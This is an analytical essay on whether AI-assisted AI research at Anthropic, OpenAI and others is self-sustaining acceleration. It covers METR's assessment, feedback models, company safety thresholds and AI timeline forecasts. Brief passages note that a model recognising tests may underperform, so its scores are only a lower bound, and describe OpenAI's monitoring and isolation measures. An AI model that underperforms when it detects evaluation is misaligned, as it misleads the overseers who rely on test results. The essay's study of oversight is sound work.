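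METR's independence has also been questioned, since the companies choose who reviews them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations, who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Under the terms Anthropic announced later that month, it cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly.

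McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. If the company included the scores and training dates of its unreleased models, other researchers could repeat METR's calculation with different baselines and check whether the acceleration remains without Mythos Preview.

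## Telling a one-time speed-up from a self-sustaining one

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is compatible both with the company staying at that pace and with it continuing to accelerate to a much higher one.

### A higher speed and a rising speed

The ECI makes the difference easy to show. A model's score rises by roughly the same number of points each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, so a steady yearly gain in points already means that efficiency is growing exponentially. Suppose two hypothetical companies gain points as follows.

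| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Speed rises 20 percent a year | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 30 | 36 |

In year 5 both companies are about twice as fast as in year 1, and the one with the single speed-up has gained more in total, 80 points to 74. By the end of year 8 it has fallen behind the other company, 140 to 165. An observer in year 5 could tell them apart only by comparing that year with year 4, when the other company was about 3 points slower. Measurements of real companies are much too imprecise to show such a small difference. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

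### Why one fast year settles little

Progress can speed up for several years without being self-sustaining, because the company's staff and chips usually grow in the same years. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would add 10 points a year, and AI then begins to help, so that each point gained in one year adds half a point to the next year's gain. The yearly gains are then 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.8, and they level off at 20. As in the reactor with an outside source, feedback of strength 0.5 multiplies the pace by at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. If staff and chips stop growing after the fourth year, the yearly gains fall to 9.4, 4.7 and then 2.3.

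With feedback of 1.1, the first four gains are 10, 21, 33 and 46. If staff and chips then stop growing, the next three gains are 51, 56 and 62. The two companies differ most clearly after this outside growth stops, but no leading AI company has tried stopping it.

Feedback can also sustain itself and still be hard to detect. Under Burtsev's approximate formula, with a reproduction number of 1.1 and the research pace he assumes for today, the effect of a small improvement grows by less than 1 percent a year. If research ran ten times as fast, the effect would grow by about 6 percent. A flat trend is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is below the threshold.

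Epoch AI points out that when companies release models more often, progress can look faster even if it isn't. One of its remedies is to draw straight lines between successive record-setting models before fitting any curve. This removes a false sign of acceleration, but the curve still can't show how much of the progress came from extra staff and chips.

### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

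- the return to research;
- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency;
- the response of research effort to capability.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. For the second number they used 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to past models' ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that doubling efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling its training compute does, by about 4.5 points.

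They had almost no evidence on the third number, so they calculated that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

The formula has a fairly simple meaning. Until now, companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep tripling their efficiency, and a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. If a model that is 7 points better triples research effort by itself, the company can stop hiring and buying chips without slowing down. A gain of roughly 15 percent per point, compounded over 7 points, is about enough. (The exact figure is closer to 17 percent, because the paper works in logarithms.)

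Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a year's gain of 7 points multiplies research effort by 1.9, well short of the required 3. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56.

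### How firm is the result?

The paper calls this a rough calculation, and its conclusion depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table shows the minimum return to research needed for the condition to hold at different values of the uplift.

| Assumption about uplift | Rise in research effort per point | Return to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold over 16 points, as in the paper | 9% | 1.8 |
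| Twofold over 16 points | 4% | 3.6 |
| Fourfold over 16 points, but labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 5.3 |
| 12-fold over 24 points | 10% | 1.5 |
| 12-fold over 16 points | 16% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa inferred a lower bound of twofold from the amount of code at Anthropic, and twofold is also the top of the range that technical workers reported in METR's survey. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that labour is only one input to research. The third row corrects for this using the weights from the earlier estimate for OpenAI, and this correction widens the gap more than halving the uplift does.

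The calculated response may be too low, mainly because it is an average over 16 points, while the condition concerns the next one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 points each raised research effort by 4 percent, the last 8 must have added about 13 percent each to reach a fourfold total. That is close to the threshold, even though the average across all 16 is 9 percent.

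In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5, which makes this more pressing. A doubling of research effort would meet the condition if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If labour is only a third of research effort, the two models would have to be within 1.5 points of each other. But the polls behind the 12-fold figure are very weak evidence, so the doubling could be mostly noise.

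The estimated return to research could also be wrong. With the paper's 9 percent, a return of about 1.8 is enough for a self-sustaining speed-up, and several of the historical estimates are near or above that. The return would be that high if efficiency had been growing sevenfold a year instead of threefold, or if research effort had been growing only 1.9-fold.

The first possibility, much faster growth in efficiency, is hard to reconcile with the ECI. Sevenfold growth in efficiency should add almost 13 points a year by itself, and growth in training compute should add more. But Claude's score rose by only 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, or about 12 a year from all causes. Assuming much faster growth in efficiency therefore requires assuming that each gain adds fewer points, and the two changes largely cancel out in the condition. Slower growth in research effort does not conflict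 with the ECI in this way, so it is the more serious threat to the result.

The third number can also be estimated without surveying staff about their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running models, multiplied by how much extra inference compute one ECI point is worth. Older data suggest that a one-point gain is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. At 30 percent, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on inference to meet the condition. At 15 percent, it could not meet the condition even by spending the whole budget on inference. The paper assumes that the inference share is still low, which would put the feedback well below the 0.56 from the staff survey. However, the 15 to 30 percent range combines two studies of different tasks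 and older models, and agents may use extra capability much better than those models did.

The calculation leaves out both the economic loop and a second one, in which research on cheaper inference lets a company run more AI researchers. The paper shows that this inference loop could push the total above 1 even when the main loop alone is below 1. It argues that the inference loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

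### Naam's argument, and METR's finding

In September 2026 the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that a runaway explosion isn't close. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Counting labour as a third of research effort raises that to 5.3 times, near the bottom of Naam's range, so much of the difference could come from how one converts staff uplift into research effort.

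Naam's other main argument was that progress as a whole showed no sign of accelerating, even though AI had become far more useful to researchers. On this view, AI made researchers more capable without making progress continually speed up. He also suggested that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, because ideas get harder to find and each further gain takes far more resources. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which summarises the debate, adds that Naam relied on OpenAI data in which AI could automate only short pieces of research.

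The calibration is consistent with the idea that AI might only maintain the pace. If models multiply research effort by 1.9 a year and the old pace requires a factor of 3 a year, staff and chips have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6. A company that slowed its hiring and chip purchases to that rate would show no acceleration, even though AI supplied more than half of the growth in its research effort. But the same example weakens Naam's inference, because it shows that a trend can stay steady while feedback is strong.

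Six weeks later, METR reported an acceleration at one leading company and attributed most of it to AI, so part of Naam's case no longer holds. He could not have seen the unreleased models behind that finding. He had acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

The finding weakens his estimate of the loop's strength less. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, feedback of 0.56 eventually raises the pace of capability growth by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A company might reach 1.9 times its old pace on the way to that level, with feedback well below 1 throughout. Even a fourfold pace would need feedback of only 0.75. The calculation can't prove that Anthropic is below the threshold, since a company above it would also pass through 1.9, but the doubling is unsurprising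 under his estimate, which implies that the acceleration will level off.

Successive estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have risen. According to Zvi, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's assessment. The later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. If the pace had settled at a new level in late 2025, adding newer models should not keep raising the estimate. But the first figure was only a minimum, and all three lie within METR's confidence interval.

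The main difficulty is still that inputs other than training compute grew too, since Anthropic also kept hiring and buying chips for experiments. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes objections from critics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind speaking for themselves. One objection was that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because spending on compute is growing even faster. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make the related point that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

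Acceleration can be self-sustaining even if each doubling takes more work than the last, because a growing AI workforce can do that work in less time. The objection is stronger if the extra work came from new chips that Anthropic bought, since the acceleration would then last only as long as spending kept growing. If the extra work came from better models, the company could keep accelerating on a flat budget.

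The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the models to supply much more of it soon. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI improved very suddenly, where great persistence uncovers many results within reach. If he is right, the rise in research effort per point could jump past 15 percent within a generation or two of models, and an average over the past two years would give little warning.

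### Measurements that would settle it

Most of the missing information is already in companies' own records or would take one internal trial to collect.

| Measurement | Result that favours a one-time speed-up | Result that favours self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Gains per model generation, with staff and compute fixed | Each comparable gain takes longer than the last | Each comparable gain takes less time than the last |
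| Shares of research spending on people, experiments and inference | Added staff and chips explain most of the growth in research effort | Better models explain most of it |
| Speed-ups by type of algorithm | Mostly in programs with little room left to improve | Also in architectures and training methods |
| Length of the development cycle | Several cycles pass with no further rise in pace | The pace rises again with each cycle |

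The first measurement is the most direct. A company could hold one team's staff and chips constant for a year, give it each new model as it arrives, and record how long each further 10 percent gain in efficiency takes. A second team that kept the old model would show how much harder the problem had become. Burtsev likewise looks at whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

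A shorter trial could estimate the third number in the condition, which is how much productivity rises with extra capability. Cunningham and colleagues want an experiment that measures this. Comparing models one point apart would be almost hopeless, since the company would have to distinguish a 15 percent gain from a 9 percent one. With models five points apart, the teams with the better model should do about 2.2 times as much research if the response is at the threshold, and 1.5 times as much if it is at the paper's estimate.

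Data on spending shares would improve two parts of the calibration. The shares show how fast total research effort has grown, and hence the return to research, and the inference share provides the estimate of feedback that doesn't rely on staff surveys. OpenAI has come close to publishing this data. It reported that internal coding's share of research compute rose 100-fold, but not what the share is now. The share must have started at or below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but it could now be 5 percent or 80 percent. OpenAI would need to publish the current share and how much it spends on staff.

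Breaking down improvements by type of algorithm would help to identify a growth spurt driven by kernels or other programs that are close to their limits. Google DeepMind could contribute examples, such as AlphaEvolve's speed-up of a program used in training Gemini. A full list would also need to include the improvements that people found without AI and the areas where AI found none.

How long observers should wait before drawing conclusions depends on the cycle length, which is the time an improvement found with one model takes to reach a later model that researchers then use. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, but training runs can overlap, so the company would have to report the cycle length separately.

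Anthropic is in the best position to publish now, because it has already compiled much of the data for METR and has promised its own analysis. Its argument that details would help competitors go faster applies most strongly to the list of algorithms and much less to spending shares and cycle lengths, from which a competitor would learn little about building a better model.

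## Thresholds written into company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for AI research into a voluntary safety policy. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is committed, at least in part, to stronger security, closer monitoring or outside review. The company's own staff decide whether a model has crossed one.

### The tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part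 of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have two thresholds, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

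| Company | Test | Meaning of "threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Capability |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and would probably accelerate further | Rate of progress, with an element of feedback |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | As useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Capability |
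| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Capability or rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Capability |

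None of these companies sets its threshold by the share of the work that AI does, although Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads. Only Anthropic's acceleration test refers to feedback, and it can be met without self-sustaining acceleration, since feedback well below the self-sustaining level can double the pace of progress.

The policies also set different thresholds for acceleration. A company progressing at 2.5 times its old pace would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's policy but reach only half the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level.

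### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubling as one year in which AI makes as much progress as it would in two years at the baseline rate. Its example is a developer that normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate would produce an 81-fold gain. To match that in one year while compute only triples, the developer would have to raise efficiency 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one.

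This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Readers of the February version thought the test could mean either, and Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that it reworded the test in April to rule out the productivity reading.

The baseline has changed too. The February version referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. In 2025 Anthropic had put the average for those years at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant a gain of more than 1,000-fold in a year. Against that baseline, an 81-fold year would be only 1.24 times the old pace. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on the years used for comparison.

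The July version requires a doubling relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. METR's estimate of 1.9x instead compares Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace in the period before October 2025. If three generations within that period progressed faster than the average, using their rate as the baseline would lower the figure.

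Nobody can observe the expected rate, so Anthropic has to estimate it. METR's figures imply that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.6. For AI to have doubled that pace and account for 80 percent of the acceleration, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one.

Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. The test also sets no confidence level, so two careful readers could draw opposite conclusions from METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which contains 2.

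### Anthropic's determinations

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The July version lists no threshold for entry-level research, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Anthropic thus dropped the threshold its models were closest to crossing, but kept one of the associated precautions because it had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

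The rewritten policy requires a risk report every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support it. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and had updated its review to cover the planned changes.

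The next report came out on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because the best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on its estimate of the pace of research, and it did not yet believe that AI had doubled that pace.

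The published estimates then moved closer to the threshold, from at least 1.5x in September's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither estimate shows a doubling, though "at least 1.5x" doesn't rule one out.

In the days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share offering. In the new text, quoted by Hyperdimensional, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This implies that Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met. Companies have a legal reason to list risks broadly in such filings, since investors can sue over an omitted material risk. Even so, "imminently" is much stronger than anything reported from the August risk report less than three months earlier.

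On 5 November, METR published its assessment of the pace and its review of the August risk report. In the review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Zvi quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work.

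Anthropic's "may imminently", METR's "plausible" and Cotra's reading are all compatible with the same underlying pace. The estimate is so close to 2 that the choice of baseline and the weight given to the word "expect" can determine whether the threshold is met. Anthropic deferred its own judgment to the analysis it promised on the same day.

The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute, and the policy excludes a doubling that comes from more staff, more compute or general productivity gains. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* raises the possibility that some of the change in Anthropic's trend comes from catching up in capabilities and resources and from a shift in focus. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its latest model is now about level with OpenAI's. This explanation would also fit METR's finding that the estimate falls to 1.4x when other companies'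 models are included.

### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its August updates. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model released with it, does not. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which does not rule out that an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

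OpenAI used five tests, in two stages. In the initial stage, the model

- finds the cause of failure in OpenAI's own failed research experiments, from their code and logs;
- writes a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version.

In the secondary stage, it

- shortens the training of a small language model, in a version of the NanoGPT task;
- improves an already trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget;
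- builds models for machine learning competitions.

Astra cut training time on the NanoGPT task by 43 percent on average and Sol by 15 percent, according to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that gives figures from the card. This means Astra made training about 1.75 times as fast and Sol about 1.17 times as fast. These gains aren't comparable with the 1.5 percent that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's version of the task, which started from heavily optimized code.

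On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, by contrast, the two models are very close. The overall score may miss a difference that matters for research, or the High threshold may separate two models that would be about equally useful in practice. The five tests can't show which explanation is right, because they all give the model a defined problem. If the definition of High hasn't changed since April 2025, OpenAI also had to judge how much Astra helps its researchers across their whole job. Zvi considers the tests too narrow to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model internally.

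Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI took some precautions alongside the determination. Before expanding its internal use of Astra for coding, the company evaluated Astra's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

Therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Both remarks are relevant to Google DeepMind's acceleration test, but neither was a determination under the company's framework of whether the test had been met.

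### What a determination proves

A company's determination is its leaders' judgment of whether the evidence meets a test they wrote themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Both bodies must approve a report only when it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk relatively small.

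Finding that a model has crossed the threshold has consequences for Anthropic, though they are smaller than the word "threshold" suggests. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would have to delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Without such a lead, the strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to adopt alone. Announcing the finding could do the company more harm than the policy's requirements, since it invites attention from regulators, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that the company planned to go public later in November. This gives Anthropic a reason to understate how much its AI speeds up research, but investors may like to hear about the acceleration,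 so outsiders can't assume that the company will understate it.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it was technically below it. Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold gives the first prediction some support, although the company had just determined that its model was below that threshold. OpenAI's finding on Astra, which Zvi credits the company with admitting, is evidence against that prediction.

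Findings that a model falls below a threshold deserve less trust than findings that it reaches one, and the gap is growing. A saturated test can't rule out a capability. OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model does worse when it recognises a test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. If Sol behaves similarly, the finding that it falls below High is less reliable than the finding that Astra reaches it.

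Outside review helps with some of this. Anthropic's reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreements, including any about what the public version leaves out. METR did this when it wrote that the public August report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and does not have to follow their conclusions.

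The rule that makes review compulsory also depends on the company's own finding, because it applies only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and its report is heavily redacted. If Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the threshold, the policy requires no outside check on that decision unless the trust asks for one. Anthropic had declared no crossing when METR conducted its reviews in 2026, so the public has its best evidence on whether a model has crossed largely because the company was willing to be examined.

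## How timeline forecasts use the threshold

Company policies require checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, while forecasters have to estimate when a future model will cross one and how fast progress will be afterwards. They usually estimate the date by extending a trend, and the later pace by using a growth model or their own judgement. Modest changes to the trend or the assumed pace can move the forecast by years.

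### From a trend to a date

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success in spring 2026. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could take over a company's programming at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, roughly the recent pace, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months, in August 2028. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it reaches 2,000 hours after about 21 months, in January 2028. The two forecasts differ by less than two weeks after two doublings, so early data would not show which one is right.

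Other assumptions matter as much as the shape of the curve. The last row of the table uses the model's horizon at 80 percent success, which was about 4 hours according to the METR chart that Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Assumption changed | Months, if all doublings take equally long | Months, if each takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 21 |
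| First doubling takes 5.5 months instead of 4 | 38 | 29 |
| Threshold is three working years instead of one | 34 | 24 |
| Starting horizon is 4 hours instead of 16 | 36 | 24 |

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the best-known AI forecasts. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. If the horizon starts at 4 hours and doubles at a steady rate, these two changes shorten the wait for automated coding from 58 months to 36. New measurements supported the first change, but he made the second because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

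### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which Cunningham and colleagues credit as an early formal model of AI takeoff, measures progress by effective training compute instead of time horizons. Davidson estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do every cognitive task people do, and how much less it would take for one that could do a fifth of them. He then projected the growth of effective compute from spending, better chips and better algorithms. In his projection, that growth speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip and software research. The forecast dates are when effective compute reaches each requirement.

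Suppose doing all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the gap takes four years to close. If AI's help raises the yearly gain from 10-fold in the first year to 30-fold in the second and 100-fold in the third, it takes a little under three. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

Research speeds up gradually in this model, so no single step is decisive. The model's forecast dates depend heavily on the estimated compute requirements. In 2023, forecasters also had almost no data on how much AI helped researchers.

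### AI 2027 and its critic

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that median had moved to 2028 and other authors expected later dates. They regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, which is consistent with thinking the events would probably come later.

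The scenario came with a timeline model that extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in a long critique that the early dates depended more on the assumed shapes of the curves than on the data.

In the worked example, the first doubling takes four months, and infinitely many shrinking doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 40 months, whatever its current length. Suppose today's best model could handle only one-second tasks instead of 16-hour ones. The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would rise from 28 months to 91 with steady doublings, but only from 21 months to 36 with shrinking ones. Little of the shrinking-doublings forecast comes from the data, since making AI almost 60,000 times less capable by the forecast's own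 measure delays the result by only 15 months.

Steady doubling is an assumption too. An AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Forecasters who think such an AI is possible therefore have a reason to expect the doublings to get quicker at some point, but they can't infer from this when the speedup will begin or how much less time each doubling will take than the last.

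Lifland disagreed with titotal about method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised to change the write-up. The project published a new model at the end of 2025. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, which nearly concedes titotal's main point. They also doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding.

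### The AI Futures Model

The new model dates a series of milestones. It defines the two concerning AI research by what a company would prefer.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
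| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The research milestone is slightly weaker than full automation of AI research. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones and still do better with both, because people remain useful for a few tasks.

In the model, human engineers and AI agents supply coding labour, which combines with experimental compute to produce experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment brings. That progress raises algorithmic efficiency, which together with training compute determines how capable the next AI system is. That system then codes better and has better research taste.

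Automating coding, the first milestone, speeds up this process, but the company's limited compute for experiments could constrain the speed-up. Further acceleration depends largely on taste, which gets more progress out of the same chips, so the forecast of what follows depends on how quickly AI's taste improves. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. In August 2026 the team made the model account for the time needed to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

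To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters combine trends in time horizon, revenue and coding uplift, giving most weight to uplift. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, but the forecasters still have to guess how much a company with automated coding would earn. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra output from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals.

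Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the threshold. The extra output has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies one of these numbers at a time, using other values mentioned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
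| Extra output doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |

The threshold matters less here than the present uplift, which is hard to measure. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's follow-up trial with programmers, which probably understated the benefit. The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive.

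The authors then adjust the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. He also gave a 25 percent chance that the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, whatever the model's estimate, because real research may contain delays that the model leaves out. Lifland expects the Automated Coder later than the model predicts, partly because of data bottlenecks and possible mistakes in the model. But he expects progress after that to be faster than the model predicts, since AI could also speed up the design and production of chips.

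The group's published forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors: probably during 2027 |

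News reports described the first of these forecasts as a delay when it appeared. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. Ten months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the author.

### The revisions of November 2026

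The largest single reason for the November revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and his co-authors infer from it that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical level. This figure is the old pace of 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

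They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
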